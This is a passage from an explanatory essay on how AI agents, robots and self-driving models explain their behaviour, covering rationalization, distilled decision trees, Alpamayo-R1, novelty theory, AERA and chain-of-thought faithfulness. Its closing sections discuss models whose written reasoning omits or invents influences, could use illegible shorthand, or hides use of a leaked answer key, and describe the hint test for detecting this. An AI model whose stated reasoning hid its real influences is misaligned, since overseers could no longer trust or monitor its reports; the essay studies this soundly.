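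The difference is large, but a sentence saying that a switch needs to be on practically tells the player what to do, while a highlighted switch leaves them to guess. The experiment therefore shows that people learn a rule faster when someone states it, but not that they understood why an agent had chosen its plan. They can only learn that from the explanation if the agent really chooses plans by their predicted success and cost, which the method assumes.

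The approach treats the person's model as empty instead of guessing it, so the robot may sometimes tell people what they already know. It still needs examples of every concept and a simulator that can produce many similar situations. Someone could provide both for a familiar warehouse, but a robot entering a new office has no simulation of the building and no classifier to recognize unexpected obstacles.

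### Saying what a person might have said

Neural networks that learn to act by trial and error often have no explicit plan to explain. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed giving the explanation a person might have given for the same behaviour. They called this AI rationalization and acknowledged that it need not reflect how the system made its decision. They argued that people often explain themselves this way too, and that others still learn something from it. They also wanted explanations fast enough for people and robots to work together in real time.

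Their agent played *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river without hitting cars or falling in. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers turned the remarks into a set of rules for generating similar sentences and used those sentences to train a neural network. The network worked like a translation program that took a game situation and a move as input and produced an English sentence.

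On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network chose a suitable type of sentence 78%, 69% and 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common type would have succeeded 17 to 20% of the time. A sentence counted as suitable if it fit the situation according to rules derived from human players, so the score doesn't measure whether the sentence gave the agent's actual reason for moving.

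The researchers then showed videos to 53 adults, who imagined depending on a robot to cross a dangerous landscape and fetch food. The three robots in the videos behaved identically, but one gave rationalizations, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the last displayed numbers. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the rationalizing robot than with either of the other two. One participant felt able to "get into" its mind, and another said it felt like a friend.

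Neither of the other robots gave reasons for its moves, so the study mostly shows that people prefer a robot that gives reasons to one that doesn't. It didn't test whether they prefer true reasons. The comment about getting into the robot's mind is a little worrying, because the sentences came from a network trained on how people talk about *Frogger*, which would have produced the same sentences for a different agent making the same moves.

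### Describing a simpler copy

A later method tries to base the explanation on what the particular agent does. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) first record the agent's situations and actions, without looking inside it. They use the recordings to train a decision tree, which predicts the agent's next action using a series of simple questions. This step, called distillation, turns complicated behaviour into a more compact form.

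To explain an action, the method takes the path of questions and answers that led the tree to predict it. A language model receives this path, a description of the environment and a few examples, and writes an explanation in ordinary English. The user can then ask follow-up questions.

The test environment was a grid of 20 rooms in which software agents acted as an engineer, who cleared rubble, and a medic, who treated victims. Some agents rescued people as soon as they found them, others explored every room first, and others followed a fixed route and ignored everything on the way. If an exploring medic walks past a victim, the path may contain only questions about which rooms the medic has visited. The language model can infer from this that the medic is exploring.

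Without the path, the language model tends to describe the agent as doing what a sensible rescuer would do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in situations where either strategy would have led to the same next move. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of cases with the path and in none without it. Giving GPT-4 examples of the agent's past actions instead of the path didn't help. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, but the gap is large. When people ask a language model why a robot did something, the answer may therefore be more sensible than the robot's actual reason.

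The path covers only the current decision, so it often gives little indication of what comes next. When an agent that rescued people immediately was about to complete a task, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with examples. For agents on a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted 65% of actions correctly from examples but identified the strategy in only 5% of cases. It detected the north-south movement but not the reason for it. Simulatability can therefore be fairly high even when the explanation is wrong.

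The researchers ran studies with people for each version of the work:

| Study | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2023) | 32, plus 5 who could ask questions | They preferred the explanations to a fill-in template, and did not prefer an expert's explanations to them |
| *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) | 40, who gave 1,106 answers, plus 10 who could ask questions | They also preferred them to explanations written from examples, and again did not prefer the expert's |
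| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations* (2025) | 29 | They predicted actions better with them, but preferred the expert's |

Participants who could ask questions found this helpful mainly when the agent was exploring, which they hadn't expected it to do. When the agent behaved as they expected, the original explanation was usually enough.

The most informative study, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), asked people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the decision path, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model had written from examples. This suggests that the explanations from examples were worse than none.

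Yet participants liked the two kinds of explanation about equally. Some recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still rated it at least as highly, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot invented details. They were university students and the task was small, but this is a fairly clear case of people failing to notice which explanations helped them. A robot company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could easily pick the harmful ones.

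Explanations can improve predictions without being faithful. The decision tree is trained to match the agent's actions, but it can match them for different reasons. If victims always lie in rooms with rubble, the tree might check only for rubble even though the agent responds only to victims. The explanation would then lead the user to a wrong prediction in the first building with a victim and no rubble. Zhang and colleagues accept that faithfulness isn't guaranteed, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

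The tree also needs a structured list of inputs, such as whether each room contains rubble, and can't work directly from camera images. As with feature attribution, someone has to decide in advance what the agent might respond to. The language models in these studies are several generations old. Newer ones may write better explanations from the same path through the tree, but they can't recover information that the tree left out.

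### Cars that write a reason before they move

In more recent systems, the controller itself produces the explanation. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces text and movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such a model for driving. The model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. The reasoning comes before the movement, but the whole process takes 99 milliseconds, which is too fast for a passenger to read the reasoning and object.

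Other driving models also write out their reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions AdaThinkDrive, which does so only when needed, to save time, and Poutine, which won a 2025 driving challenge run by Waymo. NVIDIA's researchers say that most such reasoning is too loose to be useful. They found training examples that told the driver to be careful without specifying what the car should do. Other examples cited sunny weather as a cause, or explained a decision using events that happened only later in the video.

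To avoid this, they created a dataset called Chain of Causation. People and automated systems labelled recorded drives in five steps:

- They selected video clips in which the car made a clear decision, such as stopping for a red light.
- They marked the moment of the decision, so that no later event could appear among its causes.
- They recorded what had influenced the decision, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a narrow lane.
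- They chose the decision from a fixed list of seven types for speed and eight for steering, with at most one of each.
- They combined the decision and its causes into a short explanation.

The design suits an open environment better than a fixed list of inputs would, because labellers can add new causes, such as a mattress on the motorway, without changing the system. The car still has to respond with one of the 15 listed decisions. A fixed list of decisions is reasonable for driving but would be much harder to draw up for a household robot.

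These labels were produced after the fact by a person or program that watched a clip and judged why the car had slowed down, without knowing what had made the driver do it. Some of the model's earlier training also used reasoning written by other AI models, including DeepSeek-R1. The model therefore learned to write reasons that a careful observer would find convincing. Ehsan and colleagues did something similar with *Frogger*, although here the same model also drives the car.

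The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs, to improve the reasoning and make it match the car's movement. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this improved reasoning quality by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and consistency between the reasoning and the car's actions by 37%. Because these figures measure improvement, a passenger can't learn from them how often the text and the movement still disagree.

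Because the decisions come from a fixed list, it is fairly easy to define when the text and the planned path disagree, such as when the car is yielding in the text but speeding up in the path. A mismatch is much more informative than a match, and it could trigger a warning or a safer manoeuvre. The researchers list safety checks of this kind among the advantages of written reasoning.

### Why agreement doesn't show that the reason mattered

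Suppose a car generates a message that it will yield to a pedestrian on the left, then slows down. The message matches the movement, but the car would have slowed in the same way if it had responded only to the brake lights of the van in front. Comparing the message with the car's path therefore shows whether the car took the stated action, but not whether it did so for the stated reason.

A vehicle's written reasoning may not have influenced its movement. In Alpamayo-R1, the predicted path can depend on both the written reasoning and the original images, so the model could work out the path from the images alone and write a matching sentence from the same images. The two would then agree without one causing the other. Rewarding the model for consistency between them doesn't rule this out, because it can also earn the reward by adjusting its text to fit its driving.

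NVIDIA's researchers have some evidence that reasoning helps. In difficult situations, their model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only predicted paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. But learning to name the relevant pedestrian during training could improve the model's driving even if the explanation it generates on the road has no effect on what it does. So although better driving is a good reason to use the method, it is only weak evidence that a particular explanation is true.

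Two experiments could separate these possibilities. To test whether the pedestrian mattered, researchers could remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still slows down. To test whether the sentence mattered, they could leave the images alone and replace the sentence with one about a clear road, much as researchers edit the written reasoning of language models. If removing the pedestrian changes the car's path but replacing the sentence doesn't, the explanation correctly names the cause even though the car never used the text.

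Removing one possible cause from a scene can still mislead researchers when another cause would produce the same action. If a car faces a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, it should stop even after researchers remove the pedestrian from the images, and it should also stop if they turn the light green and leave the pedestrian there. They would have to test the scene with neither the pedestrian nor the red light, and repeat the test with other streets and pedestrians, before they could say much about what makes the car stop.

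## Must a system explain unfamiliar events to itself?

A robot may need explanations for its own use as well as for people. When something unexpected happens, the right response often depends on the cause, and in an open environment nobody can list every possible cause in advance. Some researchers argue that a system can't become a general learner unless it explains unfamiliar things to itself. If they are right, developers can't leave explanation until the rest of the system works.

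### New to the world, the sensors or the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, distinguish novelty in the world, in an agent's observations and for the agent itself. They write w for a state of the world and x = P(w) for what the agent observes. P covers everything between the two, such as a camera and the software that processes its images. E is the set of world states the agent has been through, whether or not it remembers them. A new state w′ then counts as:

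- a world novelty if D_w(w, w′) > δ_w for every w in E
- an observation novelty if D_o(w, w′) > δ_o for every w in E, where D_o compares the states only as the agent would observe them
- an agent novelty if the agent can't match its observation to any situation it knows, or labels it as new.

Each D measures how much two states differ for a given task, and each δ is the largest difference at which the two states still count as the same. Novelty therefore depends on the task. A new carpet may not matter to a robot that fetches first-aid kits, but it matters to one that cleans floors.

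These definitions can disagree about the same event, as the office robot might find:

| New in the world? | New in the observations? | Does the agent register it? | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | The robot meets its first revolving door and marks it as unknown |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | It mistakes the revolving door for a glass wall |
| Yes | No | Either | Imperceptible | A new caretaker locks the storeroom at five, but the robot only works mornings |
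| No | Yes | Either | Faux | A camera fault makes a familiar corridor look strange |

An agent must notice that something is unfamiliar before it can start to explain it. If a robot mistakes a revolving door for a wall, it finds nothing to explain and looks for another way in. So even a system that is very good at explaining unfamiliar events to itself may fail because it doesn't recognize them as unfamiliar.

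### Some novelties don't need explaining

Boult and colleagues tested the effects of novelty in CartPole, a simple simulation of a cart that carries a hinged pole. An agent pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre.

Their agent predicted the result of each push and chose the one that would leave the pole closer to upright. The predictions used fixed values for gravity, pole length, push strength and so on. The researchers then gave the simulation different values from the agent's. The agent's predictions got worse as the true push strength moved away from the value it assumed. Yet it balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of push strengths, and when gravity or pole length changed.

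A steady sideways force on the cart had a different effect. As the force grew, the agent did worse, because a force to the right means that the agent should probably push left. Boult and colleagues capture this difference with a quantity called regret:

R = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

Here ℓ is the loss from an action in world w, a is the agent's action, and a* is the best available action. If regret stays at zero, the agent can ignore the novelty.

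This suggests that an agent shouldn't stop to explain every failed prediction. But it can calculate regret only roughly, and only after acting, so it has to decide whether a surprise deserves attention before it knows whether the surprise matters. CartPole also makes this easier than an office would, because the agent had only two actions and its model had the right variables with the wrong numbers. In an open environment, the cause of a surprise may be something the agent has no variable for.

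### Explaining a surprise to choose a goal

In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) presented an agent that can change its goals when something unexpected happens. They named it ARTUE, for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events, and called the general approach goal-driven autonomy. Such an agent makes a plan, predicts what it should observe as it carries the plan out, and then repeats these steps:

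- It notices a discrepancy between what it predicted and what it observes.
- It explains the discrepancy by abduction, which means forming and comparing hypotheses that would account for it.
- It forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one.
- It decides which of its goals to pursue now.

Suppose the office robot returns to the workshop with the first-aid kit and knocks, but nobody opens the door, although its plan predicted that the colleague would take the kit. If it can hear a saw running, the people inside probably can't hear the knock, so the robot should keep its goal and knock harder. If the lights are off, they have probably gone elsewhere for help, and it should change its goal from reaching the workshop to finding them. If it can see someone lying on the floor through the window, it should call an ambulance first. A robot that could only make new plans for its original goal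 would look for another way into the workshop in all three cases.

Molineaux and his colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation the US Navy uses for training. They report that it performed well and that each of its components, including explanation, was necessary. In later simulations by the same researchers, an agent that could reason about its goals did better than both an agent that planned only once and one that kept making new plans for its original goal.

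These results are decent evidence that explanation helps an agent of this design, but they don't show that every agent needs it. An agent built around an explanation component will probably do worse without it, even if a different design could manage without one. For example, a planner could simulate many possible situations behind the workshop door and choose the action that works best on average. It might look through the window first without settling on a reason for the silence.

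ARTUE also relied on rules that matched situations to goals. An explanation can lead to a new goal only if a rule covers the situation it describes. If the robot has no rule about people lying on floors, even a correct explanation won't make it call an ambulance.

### The explanation hypothesis

Thórisson makes a much stronger claim, which he calls the explanation hypothesis: generating explanations is a necessary part of general learning without a teacher. He is concerned only with explanations that a learner uses internally. His argument runs roughly as follows:

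1. A general learner has to build up knowledge about phenomena of which it knows almost nothing.
2. Much of this knowledge will be wrong at first, so the learner must treat it as hypotheses that it can revise.
3. To form sensible hypotheses, it must select the relevant part of what it already knows. Relevance depends on its current observations and goals, so nobody can do the selecting in advance. The learner needs reasons for treating one piece of knowledge as more relevant than another.
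4. Some hypotheses will conflict, because the learner sees only a tiny part of a vast world. Learning succeeds only if these conflicts decrease over time, on average.
5. To resolve a conflict, the learner must evaluate how useful each hypothesis is for its goals, which takes arguments for and against.
6. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation, so general learning requires explanation.

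The office robot might go through these steps if it found the storeroom locked on Monday evening, open on Tuesday morning and locked again on Wednesday evening. It could suspect that someone locks up at night, or that the lock sometimes jams. Its knowledge that shops close in the evening is relevant here, unlike its knowledge of bandages. If the door is open at ten to five every day and locked at ten past five, a jammed lock is probably not the cause.

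Thórisson adds that a learner may also have to apply abduction to its own explanations. If two ways of comparing hypotheses give different answers, it has to work out which method is more reliable.

He concludes that a general learner must be able to reason, must know about causes and effects, and must be capable of reflection, the ability to inspect its own knowledge. Its models of the world must also consist of parts that it can examine separately.

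### Does the definition do the work?

The first four steps are mostly convincing. The link between choosing and explaining is less convincing, because Thórisson makes it largely by definition. He describes selecting relevant knowledge as abduction "because this is what we call a process of this kind", and he defines an explanation as a coherent set of arguments. He also allows the evidence and the process of arguing to be implicit.

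With definitions this broad, a simple spam filter comes close to explaining its emails to itself. For a judgement of this kind, Thórisson requires only two hypotheses with something in common and a piece of evidence that favours one of them. A filter can compare the hypotheses that an email is spam and that it is ordinary. If the word "invoice" appears in 6% of spam and 2% of ordinary emails, finding it multiplies the odds of spam by three. This meets the minimum for a judgement, but hardly anyone would call the multiplication an explanation.

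Thórisson could reply that the filter isn't a general learner, since people chose in advance what evidence it would consider. That is a real difference, but it shows only that selecting evidence is harder for a general learner, not that the learner must use explicit arguments to do it.

The hypothesis is close to trivial if implicit arguments count, because any learner that chooses between hypotheses must have some basis for choosing. If only explicit arguments count, it becomes an interesting claim, but the six steps don't prove it. Thórisson's abstract nevertheless concludes that general machine intelligence requires reflection and an explicit representation of causal relations.

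He answers several objections, including that some method other than reasoning might produce a general learner. He replies that information about the world arrives in pieces, at different times and places, so a learner must be able to pick out one piece of its knowledge, compare it with others and revise it. In his view, anything that can do this is doing the functional equivalent of reasoning, however it works inside.

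This is probably his best argument, because he identifies something a learner in an open environment needs. When the robot discovers that the storeroom now closes at four, it should update that fact without losing what it knows about the kitchen. But a program can overwrite one entry in a table without any argument for the change. His reply therefore supports separable knowledge better than it supports explanation.

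The case for causal knowledge is similar. Thórisson points out that statistics without direction leave out information an agent needs to get things done. Suppose the corridor lights always go off at about the time the storeroom is locked. A robot that knew only this correlation might switch the lights on to try to unlock the door. To act, an agent therefore needs something that works like causal knowledge, but it could learn by trial and error that light switches don't unlock doors, without representing the reason anywhere.

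Another objection is that animals such as rabbits learn to avoid danger and find their way through a forest without explaining anything to anyone. Thórisson answers that the hypothesis applies to rabbits too. Their explanation processes can be more limited than a person's, and the rabbit needn't have access to them for any other purpose. He also says that reflection comes in degrees. This reply deals with an obvious counterexample, but it makes it hard to say what a rabbit could do that would count against the hypothesis. It also weakens the case for requiring explicit representations in machines, since he doesn't show that rabbits have them.

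Thórisson replies to critics of his definition of an argument that people can test arguments by their usefulness. For example, if flamingos are pink because they eat plants rich in carotene, changing their diet should change their colour. Such a test is a good way to find out whether an explanation is right, but it can't show that a learner needs explanations. To show that, researchers would have to build learners that differ only in whether they form explicit explanations, and compare how well they cope with unfamiliar tasks. Thórisson leaves the empirical work to future research.

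### What language-model agents do with the unfamiliar

Neural networks are the most important test of the hypothesis. In 2021, Thórisson argued that they don't learn cumulatively, because they stop learning after one long training session. They therefore never need to pick out and revise separate pieces of knowledge while in use. He also held that they don't explain anything to themselves or others.

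Experiments found that game-playing agents coped badly with novelty. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) modified the video game *Angry Birds*, in which players launch birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combined eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 types of task, and compared people with 11 baseline agents, including a random one. People did far better than the agents. Some agents were good at the normal game but did significantly worse after a novelty, and those that could adapt usually did so more slowly than people.

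These results fit the explanation hypothesis but support it only weakly. The researchers measured whether agents noticed novelties and adapted to them, not whether they explained them, so the agents may have failed for other reasons. The experiment is also old by AI standards and provides little evidence about general-purpose agents built on today's language models.

Thórisson's description fits those agents much less well. A coding agent may call a software library it has never used and get an error message. It can then write that the library probably expects a date instead of plain text, run a small test, and try another guess if the test fails. If its developers let it keep notes, it can record the solution for next time. The agent as a whole has then formed competing hypotheses, tested them and stored the result as a separate piece of knowledge that it can later correct, although the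 network itself has learned nothing in the sense that its weights haven't changed.

Supporters of the hypothesis could claim this as a success, because the agent deals with the unfamiliar by writing explanations and keeping its knowledge in separable notes. Critics could count it as evidence against the hypothesis, because the network acquired this ability from statistical training and nobody gave it an explicit representation of causes. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that the hypothesis is weak as a scientific claim. Still, some neural networks now explain things to themselves or others in any ordinary sense of "explain".

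Researchers could test whether an agent needs to explain unfamiliar errors to itself by preventing it from writing hypotheses and seeing whether it handles the errors equally well. If it did, explicit explanation would be unnecessary for those tasks, although the network might still be weighing hypotheses internally. If it did worse, writing hypotheses might normally help because they serve as explanations, or only because writing them gives the model more computation before it acts.

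### Rörbeck's four requirements

Whether or not general learners must explain things to themselves, it would be useful to have systems that can. Rörbeck, a master's student whom Thórisson supervised, proposed four requirements for them:

- **Causal knowledge.** The system must be able to acquire and use knowledge of what causes what, and keep it up to date, since an explanation can become wrong when the environment changes.
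- **Self-inspection.** It must be able to find, evaluate and modify its own knowledge.
- **Confidence estimates.** It must know how far to trust each thing it has learned. An explanation that gives a cause a 51% chance of being right is very different from one that gives it 99%.
- **Reasoning.** It must be able to derive new knowledge from what it knows and observes. If people could write all the explanations in advance, there would be no need for the system to generate them.

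These are sensible requirements for a system that explains its knowledge of complex tasks, but Rörbeck derived them from a definition of explanation and didn't test whether systems that lack one of them explain worse. Many people would also find an explanation useful without a percentage attached.

Rörbeck then considered four cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a complete intelligent agent:

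| Architecture | How it works | Rörbeck's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Chooses actions using rules and learned preferences | Could easily link an action to a rule, but would struggle to explain where a preference came from |
| LIDA | Follows a theory of human cognition, in which parts of a situation compete for attention | Too complex for the thesis, with too little focus on reflection |
| NARS | Reasons with statements that have a frequency and a confidence | Meets the requirements, but gives causal explanations only through statements about successive events |
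| AERA | Builds many small models that link causes to effects | Meets the requirements and can trace events back to possible causes |

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, illustrates the requirement for confidence estimates. If it has seen ten dogs and seven were black, it gives the statement "dogs are black" a frequency of 0.7. If it then sees many more dogs and 70% of those are black, the frequency stays the same but the confidence rises. This lets the system distinguish something that is often true from something it has good evidence for.

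NARS can also answer questions about causes if they are asked in its formal language, Narsese. If NARS has been given the statement that event E1 leads to event E2, a user can ask what leads to E2 and get E1 as the answer. But the statement only records that E2 tends to follow E1. If the office lights usually go off just before the storeroom is locked, NARS could give the lights going off as the explanation for the storeroom being locked.

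The comparison is less independent than it looks. Thórisson's group developed AERA, and Rörbeck's co-advisers included Pei Wang, the creator of NARS. AERA and NARS may well be the best suited to explaining themselves, but they are the only architectures Rörbeck examined in detail. Rörbeck excluded LIDA partly because it was too complicated to study, which doesn't mean it fails any of the four requirements. The thesis also has a placeholder where an example of NARS's weakness should be.

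### How AERA explains moving a sphere

Each model in AERA (Auto-Catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) has a left side, which describes a cause, and a right side, which describes an effect. When an observation matches the left side, AERA predicts the effect. When an observation or goal matches the right side, AERA can work backwards to a possible cause.

Rörbeck's example uses a simulated robotic arm that can move, grab and release. The arm starts with a cube in its hand, and its goal is to bring a sphere to position 15. AERA plans backwards from this goal. To carry the sphere, the hand must first grab it. One of AERA's models predicts that the "grab" command will attach an object to the hand, and another allows this only if the hand is empty and in the same position as the object. The hand therefore has to release the cube and get to the sphere's position, which is 0. From the subgoal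 of reaching position 0, AERA derives the command to move the hand by −25.

A person can find out why the arm moved by following the same chain in the other direction. The arm moved by −25 to reach position 0, where it needed to be to pick up the sphere and take it to position 15. A separate program, the AERA Visualizer, displays these links. It can show, for instance, that AERA predicted an empty hand because the "release" command matched the left side of a particular model.

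Like MYCIN's, this explanation is faithful because it shows the links the system used to choose its action. But AERA can create its own models from experience instead of depending on experts to write every rule, which makes it better suited in principle to an environment its designers don't know.

But the demonstration is tiny, with two objects, one hand and three actions, and nothing unfamiliar happens in it. A person has to read the explanation off a diagram. Rörbeck claims that AERA can explain its own decisions at every step by tracing how its goal led to each command, but elsewhere says only that it could conceivably learn to explain itself if it had a goal to do so. Rörbeck argues in the thesis that a good explanation should survive an experiment, but reports no experiment on the explanations AERA produced and no test of whether people understood them. AERA has learned harder tasks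 elsewhere, such as taking part in a simulated television interview after observing two people talk, but this doesn't show that it can explain them.

Thórisson, Rörbeck and others developed the theory further in 2023 and proposed judging a system's explanations by how well they uncover hidden patterns, identify the relevant causal chains and expose wrong background assumptions. Exposing wrong assumptions could be particularly useful to the office robot, which might have gone to the storeroom because it assumed that storerooms stay open all day.

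### Planning by argument

When Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson wrote *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (2024), AERA couldn't weigh conflicting goals or competing ways of reaching the same goal. They proposed to solve this with assumption-based argumentation, a formal method for working out which arguments can be accepted together.

The agent plans backwards from its goal, as AERA does, and treats the resulting plan as an argument that the goal is reachable. It then searches its knowledge for attacks, which are arguments that contradict something the plan assumes. For each attack, it looks for a counterattack and adds any necessary action to the plan. If it can answer every attack, the surviving set of arguments is both the plan and the explanation.

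In their example, an agent needs water and plans to walk along a path to a water hole. After setting off, it notices a dark shape on the ground and remembers seeing a snake nearby. A snake would stop it from reaching the water, so the shape is an attack on the plan. The agent throws a stone at the shape. If the shape doesn't move, the agent will conclude that it isn't a snake and carry on. If someone asks why it threw the stone, the agent can answer that it was testing whether the shape was a snake.

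This extends the idea behind goal-driven autonomy, because the agent acts to find out which explanation is right. A practical advantage is that the agent only has to repair the part of the plan that the new observation threatens, so it can do most of its planning when it has time to spare.

The stone example also shows a weakness, because a real snake might stay still. The agent's explanation would then be consistent and answer every attack the agent knew of, but the agent would walk into the snake. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation depends on the agent's experience, including any false or incomplete models. Consistency therefore offers little protection against an unfamiliar danger, because the agent can't defend its plan against an attack it doesn't know about.

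The snake is a hypothetical example. The researchers had adapted existing argumentation software to AERA's format so that the Visualizer could display the arguments, but they were still integrating the method into AERA itself. They report no experiment, so it isn't yet clear whether an agent could search for attacks quickly enough in a place where thousands of things might go wrong.

### Looking for lost keys

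Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues take a more practical approach to self-explaining agents in *Explaining Explaining*. They build Language-Endowed Intelligent Agents, which use explicit knowledge for reasoning and decisions, and machine learning for tasks such as movement and basic perception. They argue that an agent can explain its actions only if it understands them, and that this requires a high-quality knowledge base.

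In their demonstration, a simulated ground vehicle and a drone search a flat for keys that a man named Danny has lost. The vehicle is in charge. Its plan for finding lost objects requires the type of object, its appearance and where someone last saw it. Danny has said only that he lost his keys, so the vehicle asks him for the rest. The robots then search the flat one zone at a time and share the results with each other.

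When the vehicle finds the keys, it tells the drone that they are north of the couch but tells Danny that they are behind it, because the robots work with compass directions and most people prefer descriptions such as "behind". The vehicle fits each explanation to its recipient without changing the facts.

Throughout the search, on-screen panels show how each robot has interpreted Danny's words and what it sees, which tasks are on its agenda, and its "thoughts", which are its formal reasoning translated into English. An observer could see that the vehicle asked about the keys because its plan had an unmet requirement. Like AERA's links, these traces come from the reasoning itself.

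The agents don't explain anything that relies on machine learning, such as how they move within a zone. Nirenburg and colleagues think this is acceptable because people don't ask a robot how it keeps its balance. But after the office robot knocked over a visitor, the investigator's first question was whether it had detected her, and the answer could depend on the kind of perception these agents leave unexplained. Their claim that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable" is also too absolute, because researchers have already changed a language model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing one internal feature with another.

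Searching for the keys is a richer task than moving a sphere, but it is still one task in one simulated flat. The designers had divided the flat into zones beforehand, and the robots already had a plan for finding lost objects. Neither robot had to explain an event that its knowledge didn't cover. The researchers suggest the panels would help people trust the agents, but they report no user study.

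## Does a model's written reasoning explain its behaviour?

While the robots searched for Danny's keys, their panels displayed a translation of the reasoning that controlled them. A language model's chain of thought looks similar, but it may not describe the reasoning that produced the answer. The model generates this text in the same way as its answer, so a sentence in it may have influenced the answer or only come before it.

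Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

### Text as working memory

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to expect some of a model's written reasoning to affect its behaviour. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only through the text, which the model takes as input when producing later tokens. If a task needs enough steps, each depending on the one before,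 some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. Similarly, a person multiplying two six-digit numbers needs paper, and what they write is part of the calculation.

A model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to be understandable to people, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in the ordinary way because they learned from human writing. They also distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to. A model may write a paragraph of reasoning on an easy task even though it could have answered straight away. Even when the task is hard, it may leave out some of what influenced it.

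Many of the questions people ask about agents concern easy steps. Planning a week of deliveries for a whole building might require a lot of written reasoning, but a model can probably infer without writing anything that a storeroom with a sign reading "Supplies" might contain a first-aid kit. Its written reason for choosing the storeroom might therefore have had no effect on the choice.

### Changing the text to see if the answer changes

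In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They gave an assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning, which was typically about four sentences long. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

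The results varied widely between tasks. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Reasoning also improved the model's accuracy more on algebra, from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning.

This mostly fits the working-memory argument. An exception was a set of logic puzzles, where the text had the second-largest influence on answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from extra computation. Rewording the text made little difference, which suggests the model wasn't using its exact phrasing to encode information.

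On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. The models tested are old, but the pattern makes sense because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down.

These tests can't settle whether the text accurately explains the answer. People sometimes decide at once and then write down their actual reason, so a text can be accurate even if removing it changes nothing. A text can also influence the answer while leaving out whatever mattered most.

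### Omission, invention and illegibility

Written reasoning can fail as an explanation in several ways. Suppose the office robot's instructions mention that the facilities manager likes it to use the far corridor, and the robot goes to the storeroom because of this remark.

- **Omission:** the text compares the rooms but never mentions the remark.
- **Invention:** the text gives the "Supplies" sign as the reason, although the robot would have gone there without it.
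- **Illegibility:** the text mentions the remark, but in a shorthand or language that the colleague can't read.

Illegibility is the easiest of these to check, because a reader can notice it without knowing what happened inside the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer).

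Graders scored five models' written reasoning on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Converted to percentages, the average scores were 97% to 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The graders marked some texts down for being circular or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. So illegible reasoning was rare in these models, at least on exam-style questions.

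Coverage is a less reliable guide to omission, and it can't detect invention. If a model copied an answer from a leaked key and then wrote a complete proof, the proof could get full marks for coverage. Emmons and colleagues don't claim to measure faithfulness, because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. They also graded raw chains of thought, but users of some products see only a summary.

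### The hint test

Researchers can test for omission by creating an influence themselves, so that they know what the text should mention. The usual procedure is called the hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
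4. Check whether the new chain of thought acknowledges using the hint.

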